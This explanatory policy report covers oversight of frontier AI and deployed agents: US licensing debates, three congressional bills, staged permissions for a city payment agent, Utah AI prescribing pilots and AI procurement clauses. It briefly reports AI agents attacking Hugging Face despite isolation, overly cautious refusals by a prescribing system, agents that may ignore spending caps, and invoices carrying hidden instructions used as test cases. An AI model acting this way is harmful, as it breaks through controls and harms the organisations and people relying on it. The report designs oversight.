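The administration finished its framework by 3 August. A White House official confirmed this to CBS News but gave no details of its contents (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The administration had still not released the text by 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unclear, including which models the framework covers, who has seen it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A ban on sharing could affect safety directly, because Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models before release, and the ban would remove one of the few independent checks that already exist.

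Conner, who writes on the legal site Lawfare and works at the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. The government removed one company's models from the market. Two weeks later, another company restricted its launch at the government's request and then waited for approval. Conner argues that this sequence of steps amounted to licensing, even though no single step did.

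In June, Axios described a shadow AI policy made up of interventions in particular companies, with few published standards. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico that the process was "almost vibes-based", according to PYMNTS. He blamed officials who had dismissed the risks and so had neither prepared nor hired experts.

Conner's description fits June and July well. A licence normally requires permission, a standard for granting it, and a penalty for going ahead without it. OpenAI appears to have needed permission in practice, and the directive against Anthropic showed what a penalty might look like. There was no published standard, so developers had the burdens of a licensing system but couldn't check what they had to do to pass. But his evidence comes mainly from two companies in one summer. It doesn't show that the government has approved every major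 release since, or that it would have punished OpenAI for refusing.

His concern about abuse is partly hypothetical. He imagines a president who gives one party's national committee early access to a powerful model before an election and denies it to the other. No one has reported this happening, but the secrecy would make it hard to detect, and the administration was already in court with Anthropic over a separate attempt to label the company a supply chain risk. The Center for American Progress objects to the lack of rules, courts and disclosure around the action against Mythos, though it accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

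Some of these problems could be fixed while keeping the tests classified. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) observes that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards, since these centres already do secure work for the government and do not depend on AI developers for money. It also recommends that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests a public screen, based on computing power or capability, so that developers would know whether to expect a review while the test itself stayed classified. A capability screen would be safer, because many strong models now fall below the usual compute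 thresholds.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in early December the White House's SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. That is very little time to find qualified auditors. By comparison, Illinois has given its developers until 2028.

### Three proposals in Congress

Congress could replace these improvised conditions with written ones. Three proposals were under discussion in early December 2026, but none had become law. Hashim and colleagues compare them and find that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee evaluations and would let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in which of a developer's actions would be subject to conditions.

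| Proposal | What would be conditional | The condition | Who would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Nothing in ordinary times; development, release and internal use in an emergency | The Commerce Secretary has not found an imminent catastrophic risk | Licensed independent organisations |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Every release of an advanced model | Approval before release | Independent organisations |
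| SAFE AI Act (Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Use inside the company as well as release; possibly the pace of development | The model meets safety standards set by the government | Government evaluators inside the company |

According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (July 2026), the Commerce Secretary could issue an emergency order suspending a model for 45 days on a preliminary finding. A final order would need a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk and would expire after 90 days, so a model could be off the market for 135 days before the Secretary had to make a fresh finding. Each order would have to state the conditions for lifting it, and Congress would receive a copy. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Violating an order could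 cost up to $10 million a day.

This is close to what critics of the June directive said was missing. The July text would also make these orders the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk, which would rule out using export controls for that purpose. The bill might not have protected Anthropic, because it defines a frontier model by a threshold of 10^26 operations, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less. For a model below the threshold, the Secretary would have no emergency power and the developer would have no protection from improvised measures. The July text lets the new regulator raise the threshold by rule but not lower it. Targeted News Service reported that Trahan released an updated summary on 19 November, so some of these details may have changed. The July version's ban on new state rules is already gone.

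Under the FRONTIER bill's test for acceptable risk, independent organisations would judge whether a developer's safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A more profitable or more popular model could therefore carry more risk and still pass, even if the people who bear the risk are not the ones who benefit. A fixed limit, like the city's $150,000, does not change when a system becomes more useful.

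Hashim and colleagues think MONITOR would turn current practice into law. Schiff introduced it on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Its main advantage over FRONTIER is that somebody would have to examine a model before release, even if nobody had raised an alarm. The drawback is that every release, including minor ones, would have to wait for the regulator. Without enough skilled staff, an approval system would either cause long delays or approve models without real scrutiny, and Khan's criticism suggests that the government did not have enough such staff in the summer.

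The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Its sponsors published an outline, announced in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), and then a discussion draft. The Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. If the city's agent sent a builder's payment to a thief, the builder might have a claim against the company that trained the model, depending on how the final text defines such actions. The Act would also let the government require companies to limit how quickly their models' capabilities grow and to keep a specified amount of human oversight over the models' development.

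Under the draft, the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost at once, but most other measures would start after 18 months. At its recent pace of a new model about every two months, OpenAI would release roughly nine more before then. The draft is the only one of the three proposals with a Republican sponsor. To become law, any of them would need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

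### Use inside the developer

Conditions on release don't cover the period before release, when a model may already be dangerous. A developer usually runs a new model internally before releasing it, often as an agent with access to the company's code and computers. The executive order allows developers to ask whether a model still under development is covered, but its review period counts back from a planned release, so the order doesn't limit what the model does during internal use.

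The break-in at Hugging Face shows the limits of setting conditions only on release. It happened in the same month that officials reportedly approved GPT-5.6 for a broad launch. If the agents ran on experimental models, as California alleges, a flawless review of every released model would not have prevented the attack. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra raises a similar question, because withholding a model from customers does not stop employees from using it.

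Developers' own policies only partly cover internal use. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development for models at the critical level, but its main requirement for models at the high level applies before deployment. In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its safety reviews to large internal deployments of models that could speed up AI research. The summaries of internal risk that California requires inform officials but don't give them the power to stop anything.

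FRONTIER's emergency orders would cover internal use, but only after someone discovered the danger. SAFE would require testing before internal deployment, but a developer produces many experimental versions, and a 20-day evaluation of each would nearly halt its research. A less burdensome rule would restrict where the model runs. An untested version could run on a network with no route to the internet and no credentials for real systems, and the developer would complete the full tests before lifting those restrictions. This only helps if the isolation holds, and OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated from each other when they attacked Hugging Face. An outside evaluator should therefore test the barriers as well as the model.

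### Open weights

The other gap is that a developer cannot recall a model once anyone can download its weights. Anthropic can close a stolen Mythos account, but the developer of an open model cannot cut off people who already have the weights. Users can also remove the model's filters with some further training. An order against the developer would stop new downloads from its own site, but existing copies would keep running.

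The developer of an open model therefore has to meet every condition before release. It should test the model with its safeguards removed and after the kind of further training an attacker might give it, because some users will have that version. This is the row with no filters in the earlier calculation, where all 100 attackers get help. If that result is unacceptable, the developer can release a weaker model openly or keep the strong one on its own servers.

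The August framework reportedly leaves open models alone. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) says the framework depends on voluntary cooperation from developers, which laboratories in rival countries are not expected to give. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said it "was never going to be the right tool" for Kimi K3 or Qwen, two advanced open models from China. A mandatory American law would have much the same problem, because it could bind American companies that host or sell those models but not the laboratories that publish them.

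The conditions placed on a closed model are useful for a limited time, because an open model may catch up with it. Outsiders copied GPT-2 before its staged release was over. Suppose that power companies need three months to repair the flaws a new model can find. If an open model with the same ability appears after six months, early access for trusted partners will have given the companies enough time. If it appears after two, attackers have a month to exploit the many flaws that remain. The restriction is worth having in both cases, provided the companies use the time to make repairs.

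Conditions on a release can also push users towards models that have none. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) argues that American limits on releases and exports threaten to slow innovation at home and help Chinese rivals sell their models abroad. A 12-day delay probably had little such effect. But a sudden ban on foreign users gives a company that lost Claude overnight good reason to choose a model that no government can switch off. The directive may have made one model harder to misuse but also made unrestricted models more attractive. Published rules and some notice would reduce that effect, and the government could still act at once in an emergency.

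## Widening an agent's permissions in stages

Developers and governments decide whether a model reaches the market and with which safeguards. The organisation that runs an agent then decides how much the agent may do. It is safer to start the agent with almost no power to act and to extend its permissions only when the evidence from one stage justifies the next. If the city gave its payment agent full permissions at the start, it would discover most faults by losing money.

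### Five stages for the payment agent

At every stage below, a person must approve any change to a supplier's bank details.

| Stage | Tools and credentials | Spending caps | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Shadow running | Reads live invoices and purchase orders; its login cannot change anything | $0 | Clerks pay invoices as before and compare their decisions with the agent's |
| 2. Approval of every action | Also prepares payments and drafts changes to bank details | $0 without a clerk | A clerk approves each payment |
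| 3. Approval of risky actions | Also releases small payments | $500 each, $20,000 a day | A clerk approves larger payments, new suppliers and resent invoices, and checks the rest the next day |
| 4. Review after the fact | Releases payments to any approved supplier | $5,000 each, $400,000 a day | A clerk checks every payment within one working day |
| 5. Sampling | As in stage 4 | As in stage 4 | A clerk checks a random tenth of payments and every case that somebody has flagged |

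Shadow running takes staff time but can't lose money. It also lets the city measure how often its own clerks pay an invoice twice, which it has never counted. Its weakness is that no outsider reacts to the agent's decisions, so a supplier whom the agent would have underpaid doesn't complain, and a thief doesn't learn which forged letter would have worked.

In stage 2, the clerk can't approve all 2,000 actions a day, because that would mean a decision every 14 seconds. Most of the actions are harmless, such as opening a file. If the clerk has to approve only the 200 payments, they have about two minutes for each.

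The daily cap fills a gap in the vendor's safety note. If invoices of up to $5,000 normally total $300,000 a day, a cap of $400,000 leaves room for a busy day and reduces the worst case from $10 million to $400,000. The cap should apply to all running copies combined. The payment system or the bank should enforce it, because an agent instructed to stay under the cap may fail to do so.

Reviewing the agent's decisions afterwards is much more useful if the money has not yet left the city's account. The city can have the agent schedule each payment for the following afternoon, so a clerk who finds a mistake in the morning can still cancel the payment.

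The log and the stop control should be ready before stage 1. For each action, the log should record what the agent read, what it did, which versions of the model and scaffold were running, and who approved the step. The agent must not be able to edit the log. Someone in the finance office should be able to stop the agent by canceling its login and pending payments, without calling the vendor. The city should test this stop control at each stage, while its clerks can still handle 200 invoices a day by hand.

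### Utah's prescribing pilots

In October 2026, a startup called Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI system issues initial prescriptions for acne. A physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for patients 101 to 500, and then checks a weekly sample.

Published accounts of the Utah pilot's stages differ. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes daily reviews in the second stage and a weekly sample in the third. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), quoting the company, reports two physicians in the first stage, reviews at least weekly in the second, and a 10 percent sample each month in the third. According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, the second stage covers about 500 further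 patients, which would end it near the 600th patient. Daily reviews would catch a wrong prescription sooner than weekly ones. An organisation planning its own stages should write down exactly how many cases each one covers and how soon someone reviews them.

The permissions are narrow. The system can choose only from preapproved treatments, and the pilot excludes children, severe acne and oral drugs. A city could set a similar limit by letting its agent pay only suppliers already on file.

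Nolla says that moving to the next stage requires 95 percent agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The first two stages must also last at least four and eight weeks, respectively. The state's approval matters because the company benefits from moving on, and Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, is also one of the physicians overseeing the pilot. Fadul told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand, a step similar to shadow running.

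In an earlier Utah pilot, Doctronic's system renews existing prescriptions but can't start a new drug or renew a controlled substance. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) has physicians review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every renewal after it reaches the pharmacy, and from then on they review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month. Patients and pharmacists can refer any case to a physician, and either the Office or Doctronic can end the agreement at any time.

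Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the pilot was still in its first stage seven months into the 12-month agreement. In the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. When the physician asked for more information, a second physician looked at the case. In 97 percent of cases, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate.

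With a pass mark of 95 percent, like Nolla's, Doctronic would fail on the first figure and pass on the second. The second figure, 97 percent, is weaker evidence because the second physician saw only the cases that the first had questioned, which could only raise the score. A fairer method would also send some of the renewals that the first physician agreed with to a second physician, who would not know the first one's verdict. According to slides from the State of Utah, clinicians agreed with the system as often as with each other, so part of the remaining disagreement is probably ordinary variation between doctors. Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the cases, but the state has started an independent evaluation.

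The pilot also shows how planned oversight can be relaxed. The draft agreement requires review of every renewal in the second stage, but Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will check 10 percent. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern. The board wanted the pilot suspended and said it had learned of the pilot only after the system was live. The state replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The city can avoid a similar dispute by showing its plan to its auditor before the agent starts.

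### How many clean cases are enough

A short record without errors proves little, as the numbers in the acne pilot illustrate. By the 3/n rule, 100 cases without an error would put the 95 percent upper bound on the error rate at about 3 percent, and 500 would put it at about 0.6 percent. These bounds are illustrative, not the pilot's results, and the pilot's own test allows some disagreement. If a treatment seriously harmed one patient in 1,000, there would be a 90 percent chance of seeing no such harm in the first 100 patients and a 61 percent chance of seeing none in the first 500.

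Now suppose the city wants to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its agent fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 actions. With no failures, it needs 3 ÷ 0.0001, or about 30,000 actions, which takes 15 working days. With one failure it needs more. If m is the number of failures to expect at the limit (actions × 0.0001), then:

chance of at most one failure = e^(−m) × (1 + m)

This falls to 5 percent when m is 4.74, so the city needs about 47,400 actions.

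| Failures found | Actions needed | Working days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 15 |
| 1 | 47,400 | 24 |
| 2 | 63,000 | 32 |

A good agent can easily miss the 15-day target. The vendor found four double payments in 10,000 invoices, or roughly 100,000 actions. An agent with that failure rate would have about a 30 percent chance of completing 30,000 actions without a failure. The city should therefore allow time for a longer trial. It should also fix the length in advance, because each extension after a failure gives a bad agent another chance to pass. For an agent at the limit, one extension from 30,000 to 47,400 actions raises the chance of passing from 5 percent to nearly 8 percent.

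One failure in 10,000 actions may also be too many. That is 50 failures a year, and if each is a wrong payment, the city can afford only 28. Showing that the rate is no higher than 28 a year takes about 53,500 actions without a failure, or 27 days. Counting invoices instead of actions takes the same number of days, and it avoids treating ten actions on one misread invoice as ten separate pieces of evidence.

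These counts include only checked actions. If the city moved straight to a 10 percent sample, checking 30,000 actions would take 150 days instead of 15. The city should therefore collect most of its evidence before stage 5.

Sampling is better at revealing a change than at preventing losses. If the agent makes 20 double payments a year, a 10 percent sample will include about two of them. If a fault raises the rate tenfold, the first double payment will appear in the sample after 12 or 13 working days on average. By then the agent will have made about ten, costing the city $50,000. The city can shorten this delay by also checking every resent invoice, since the vendor has already warned that the agent pays some of them twice. Nolla likewise plans to supplement its random sample by reviewing every case that involves an escalation or a side effect.

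### When to restart the count

Like the safety note, a clean record applies to only one configuration. If the vendor installs a new model after the agent has completed 30,000 clean actions, the city has no record for the new agent. The new model may be better on average and still fail on an invoice the old one handled correctly.

Doctronic will face this problem if it acts on its early results. Physicians found 31 percent of the system's refusals overly cautious, and the company says it can tune the system to approve more. It also hopes to add new medicines. The 91 percent agreement rate was measured before either change, so it would not describe the tuned system or decisions about the new medicines.

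The count must restart when the agent takes on harder cases, even if the software stays the same, because the earlier record doesn't show how well it handles them. Suppose the city adds building contracts, which involve part payments and sums held back until the work is finished. If these make up 5 percent of invoices and the agent gets 1 percent of them wrong, it will make 25 more wrong payments a year, nearly the whole allowance of 28.

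Wider permissions can also bring an agent harder cases. A thief gains little by sending a false invoice for $4,900 while clerks approve every payment, but the same invoice becomes worth sending once the agent can pay that amount alone.

A restart doesn't have to send every task back to the first stage. The city can keep ordinary invoices at stage 4 while building contracts go through stage 2. After a model update, the city can replay the past month's invoices through the new version in shadow mode, probably within hours, and then run a shorter period of approvals. Some live supervision is still necessary because replaying old invoices can't show how the new version handles new tricks.

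California applies a similar rule to driverless cars. According to the law firm Covington (2026), manufacturers need a permit modification to change any of seven things, including the level of automation and the days on which the cars operate. A modification brings further mileage requirements.

### Staged permits for driverless cars

Under rules adopted in April 2026, a manufacturer in California must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to run a commercial service. Each testing phase must cover at least 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. The manufacturer must also prepare a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is safe.

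Fifty thousand miles is too few to prove that a car is safer than a human driver. If a car has no injury crashes in that distance, the upper bound on its injury crash rate is 60 per million miles. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, uses a human rate of 3.77 per million for comparison. A car could therefore pass without injuring anyone and still be up to 16 times as dangerous as a human driver. Showing a rate below the human one would take about 800,000 miles without an injury crash, and showing the same for serious injuries would take about 14 million miles without a serious injury. The mileage requirement can expose gross faults, but evidence about rarer harm must come from later stages.

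Waymo went through an earlier version of these stages. In 2018 the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates passenger service, created pilot permits that allowed rides but no fares. Later permits allowed fares, with or without a safety driver. Waymo's permissions widened slowly. According to CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs* and its press releases, Waymo could charge for rides with a safety driver from February 2022, carry passengers without one from November 2022, and charge for driverless rides in San Francisco from August 2023.

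Waymo's own analysis of 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 finds 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 percent fewer than the human benchmark. The best independent check is from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It reports 81 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers had, and 68 percent fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police. In Austin, the rate of these reportable crashes was 4 percent higher than for human drivers, though the sample was small.

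The two analyses agree closely on injuries despite using different periods and methods, which is reassuring. But IIHS depended on mileage that Waymo provides voluntarily. No other company provided its mileage, so IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) adds that robotaxis often drive empty, which lowers injury figures because fewer people are in the car.

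Both comparisons also leave out freeways, which California barred Waymo's cars from using in November 2026 after trouble at a road closure. A good record on city streets was limited evidence of how the cars would perform on freeways, just as an agent's good record on ordinary invoices is limited evidence of how it would handle building contracts.

It is hard to say how much the permits contributed to Waymo's safety record. Waymo and its rival Cruise received permission to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco on the same day in August 2023. Within three months, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Program Permits Issued* still lists a Cruise permit as suspended. Both companies had passed through the stages, but only Waymo kept its permission. The permits may have contributed to safety more by giving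 the state crash reports and permission it could revoke than by selecting good companies.

### Accelerated drug approval

Under accelerated approval, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a company sell a drug for a serious illness on early evidence, such as shrinking tumours. In exchange, the company must run a confirmatory trial to show that patients live longer or feel better. For patients with few other options, early access can be worth the risk. But the promised evidence can be hard to get once the drug is on sale.

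In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department examined 278 accelerated drug approvals. Of these, 104 had incomplete confirmatory trials, and 35 of the 104 had at least one trial past its original completion date. Medicare and Medicaid had spent more than $18 billion over four years on drugs with overdue trials. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024) followed 46 accelerated approvals for cancer drugs, granted from 2013 to 2017, for more than five years. Confirmatory trials had shown a clinical benefit for 43 percent of them, while seven still had no final outcome.

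Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, shows that a conditional approval can stay in place for years after the condition fails. The FDA approved it in 2011 on the condition that a further trial confirm its benefit. That trial, published in 2019, found no benefit, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023.

These delays have several causes, including the difficulty of recruiting patients for a trial of a drug they can already buy. But the company also has less reason to hurry once it has permission to sell. In late 2022 Congress responded by allowing the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before approval, and by speeding up the withdrawal of approvals.

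A city could make the same mistake by raising the agent's limit to $5,000 in December and promising to review the results in the spring. By then the clerks may have other jobs, and nobody will want to take the work back. The wider permission should instead have an end date, when the agent's limit automatically returns to the previous stage unless someone has signed off on the evidence.

### How well people supervise

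All five stages depend on people noticing mistakes, and people are often bad at this when a machine is usually right. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion over other evidence. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists gave the right category 82 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80 and 20 percent. The experiment was artificial, but it suggests that expertise only partly protects a reviewer from automation bias.

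Rare mistakes are also easier to miss. *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reports that volunteers looking for tools in cluttered images missed 7 percent of them when half the images contained a tool, but 30 percent when only one in 100 did. A clerk who checks every payment will see a double payment about once in 12 or 13 working days, which makes double payments much rarer than the tools were in either case. Invoices aren't cluttered images, and software can help to match them, but the clerk also goes a long time between finds.

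Missed errors weaken the calculation as well as the safeguard, because they are recorded as clean actions. If clerks catch 70 percent of errors, 30,000 apparently clean actions support an upper limit on the error rate of only about 1 in 7,000. Supporting a limit of 1 in 10,000 would take about 43,000 actions, or 22 days.

Users who get frequent approval requests and nearly always grant them may stop reading them. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approve 93 percent of permission requests. This doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests may deserve approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent run without step-by-step approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared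 with 5 percent for new users. They seem to have replaced routine approval with watching the agent and stepping in, though the study doesn't show whether they stepped in at the right moments.

Having a person monitor an agent has its own problems. IIHS warns that drivers who supervise partly automated cars tire from the monotony, and that many trust the technology too much. A clerk who reads the log of an agent that takes 2,000 actions a day faces much the same risks.

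The city can reduce approvals by removing permissions the agent doesn't need. Anthropic found in 2025 that restricting the files and network connections available to Claude Code cut permission requests by 84 percent in its own use. Similarly, if a payment agent can't open payroll, a clerk never has to decide whether to let it. For the remaining approvals, the clerk needs a check that can reveal fraud, such as phoning the supplier on a number already on file. The call will probably expose a forged letter that the clerk might not detect by looking at it.

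The city can also test its guess that approvers catch nine in ten forged bank-detail requests. It could slip 30 realistic forgeries into the queue over several months, with a block to ensure that no money moves if one is approved. If the approvers caught all 30, the city could be 95 percent confident that they miss no more than about one in ten. Occasional forgeries should also keep them more alert, although the result may then slightly overstate how many they would catch without the test.

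If approvers catch fewer forgeries, the agent may still be acceptable. With double payments costing $100,000 a year, total losses stay within the city's $150,000 tolerance as long as approvers catch at least half of the forgeries. If they catch less than half, the city should add a second approver or make the phone call compulsory before it widens any other permission.

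## Writing the tender and the contract

To widen its agent's permissions safely, the city needs the vendor to provide a complete log, a way to stop the agent and a warning before the model changes. The vendor does not have to provide any of these unless the contract requires it. The city has the most influence while several vendors are still competing, so it should put its requirements in the tender, the document that describes what it wants to buy and invites offers.

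### Stating the task and the failure limit

Under IEEE 3119, a 2025 standard from the engineering association IEEE on buying AI, the buyer defines the problem before assessing vendors. "An AI agent for accounts payable" is too vague a definition. The city's tender should give the number of invoices, the share that arrive as scans, the systems the agent must work with, the $5,000 payment limit and the steps that need a person.

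The tender should also give the number of wrong payments the city can tolerate, which is 28 a year, or 0.056 percent of invoices. Bidders need a definition of a wrong payment, because otherwise a vendor could blame a double payment on the supplier who sent the invoice twice. The city could count any payment to the wrong supplier, for the wrong amount, for an invoice it has already paid, or without a matching purchase order.

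A second limit should cover how often the agent stops to ask a clerk. Without one, the agent could avoid all wrong payments by referring every invoice to a clerk, which would save no work. In the vendor's safety note, the agent stopped 150 times in 10,000 invoices. At that rate it would stop three times a day for the city, and a limit of 3 percent would allow six stops a day.

Limits on results leave bidders free to choose how to meet them. One vendor might use a better model, while another might add a few lines of ordinary code that compare each invoice with those already paid. The second method is probably cheaper, and the city has no reason to rule it out.

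### Asking bidders for evidence

Every bidder should provide a release safety note for the exact configuration it is offering and answer the same list of questions. The list should cover the three subjects missing from the vendor's note: how to stop the agent, what it logs, and how it handles instructions hidden in an invoice.

Vendors often answer such questions with certificates. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. A certificate shows that an outside auditor found that the organisation has policies, clear responsibilities, risk assessments and regular reviews. The standard covers the organisation's procedures and sets no maximum failure rate for its products.

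SOC 2 is an accountant's report on a company's controls. A "type 1" report assesses their design on a single date, and a "type 2" report also assesses whether they worked over a period, usually several months. Every report covers security, and the company can add availability, confidentiality, privacy or processing integrity. Processing integrity means that a system handles transactions completely and accurately. This is closest to the city's concern, so the city should check whether the report includes it. Even then, the accountant tests the company's controls and does not measure how often a model misreads an invoice.

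FedRAMP is the US government's programme for assessing the security of cloud services, and it lets one agency reuse another's assessment. Authorisation does not show that an agent hosted on the service will do its task correctly. The agent could still make errors such as paying the wrong supplier.

All three documents have some value, because a thief who breaks into the vendor's systems could take over the agent. The city should check that each document covers the payment agent, not only the vendor's older products, and read the exceptions the auditor listed.

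### Running a trial on the city's own invoices

The vendor chose the invoices in its tests, so the city's archive of paid invoices is a better source of test cases. Each bidder's agent can process last year's 50,000 invoices in a copy of the payment system, and the city can compare the results with what its clerks did. Where the two differ, someone has to check which was right, since the clerks also made mistakes. The comparison won't reveal mistakes that the agent and the clerks both made.

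The pass mark has to be stricter than the limit, because a bad agent can do well in a trial by luck. With 19 wrong payments in 50,000 invoices, the 95 percent upper bound is just under 28 a year. With 20, it is 29. The city should pass an agent that makes at most 19. If the city has two years of invoices, the equivalent pass mark is 43 in 100,000.

| True number of wrong payments a year | Chance of passing with one year's invoices | Chance of passing with two years' invoices |
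|---|---|---|
| 10 | over 99% | over 99% |
| 15 | 88% | 99% |
| 20 | 47% | about 70% |
| 28 | 5% | 4% |

An agent that matched the vendor's estimate of 20 a year would fail the shorter trial more often than it passed. Using the second year's invoices adds little expense beyond computing and staff time to check the differences, and is much fairer to a vendor whose agent is good enough. The city should announce the pass mark in the tender, before any bidder has a result to dispute.

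The archive probably contains few attacks, so the city has to add forged letters and invoices with hidden instructions. It should keep all test cases secret from bidders, who could otherwise tune their agents to them. The trial contract should also forbid bidders from training on the invoices, which contain suppliers' bank details.

*AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), a consultant's advice to private buyers, adds that a demonstration on a separate connection to the model reveals little about the service staff will use. The trial should therefore run on the full agent, with the permissions and limits it will have in use. The city should also download the agent's log and test the stop control during the trial, so that it can reject a vendor whose product lacks the advertised features.

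### The GSA clause

For the contract, the city can borrow from the AI clause of the US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies. GSA published the final text of the clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, in memo RGO-2026-01, and it took effect on 19 October 2026. The clause is a class deviation, a departure from GSA's purchasing regulations. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), it stays in force until GSA withdraws it or makes it permanent through formal rulemaking. Contracting officers, who manage federal contracts, can also add it to existing ones.

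According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), the clause applies when the government buys a chatbot, an agentic system or another product in which a large language model is a material feature, and the model receives or produces government data. It does not apply if the contractor uses the model only in its own internal systems. This exception could leave out some important agents. If the city hired a bookkeeping firm to pay its invoices and the firm used an agent internally, a clause with this scope might not apply, although the same money would be at risk.

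Where the clause applies, its main terms are these:

- It overrides any conflicting vendor policy or terms of service, including terms that a user accepts by clicking.
- The contractor must report a material violation of the clause to the contracting officer within 72 hours.
- The contractor has seven calendar days to report a material change that makes the model's outputs more biased, less truthful or otherwise worse, or that weakens its safety guardrails or limits on its behaviour.
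- Before replacing a model, the contractor must make reasonable efforts to let the government use the new one alongside the old, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one.
- The government may run its own automated tests on the system as its staff use it, and may suspend use "at any time".
- The contractor must impose the clause on subcontractors that handle government data and help to design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor the model. This is flowdown, the passing of contract terms down the supply chain.
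- If the government ends the contract because the contractor failed to meet it, the contractor's liability for decommissioning costs, the costs of taking the system out of use, stops at 25 percent of the value of the affected order.

The contractor has seven days to report a change after identifying it, so the notice can arrive after the change. The city's agent would process 1,000 invoices in that time. If a new version paid 1 percent of them wrongly, the city would lose $50,000, a third of its yearly tolerance, before the contractor had to report the change.

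Many of the duties also require the contractor only to make an effort. For example, Zava warns against treating access to a replacement model as guaranteed. If another company decides when a model is retired, the contractor only has to pass on the news within five business days and make best efforts to provide the replacement when it becomes available. This is realistic, since a vendor building on Claude or GPT cannot make Anthropic or OpenAI keep an old model running, but it leaves the buyer with much of the risk.

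### How the drafts changed

GSA circulated a first version of the clause in January 2026, according to Holland & Knight (2026), and a fuller draft in March, shortly after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. It had planned to add the clause to its large catalogue of standing contracts that spring. *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026) reports that GSA postponed the addition and gave industry two more weeks to comment. GSA issued a second draft on 17 June, with comments open until 3 August.

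| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | AI systems generally, including those a contractor uses to perform the contract | Large language models that process government data | Language-model products that the government buys, with agents named |
| Suppliers | The contractor answers for every company that provides or runs the AI | Duties depend on the supplier's role | Duties follow the suppliers that handle government data |
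| Foreign AI | Banned | Screening according to risk | The contractor need not pass the foreign-control rules on to fully open models or open-source components |
| Political neutrality | A list of "unbiased AI principles" | Principles kept | Reasonable efforts towards accuracy and objectivity |
| Suspension | Until the contractor solves performance problems | The same | At any time |
| Decommissioning costs | No limit | A limit | 25% of the affected order |

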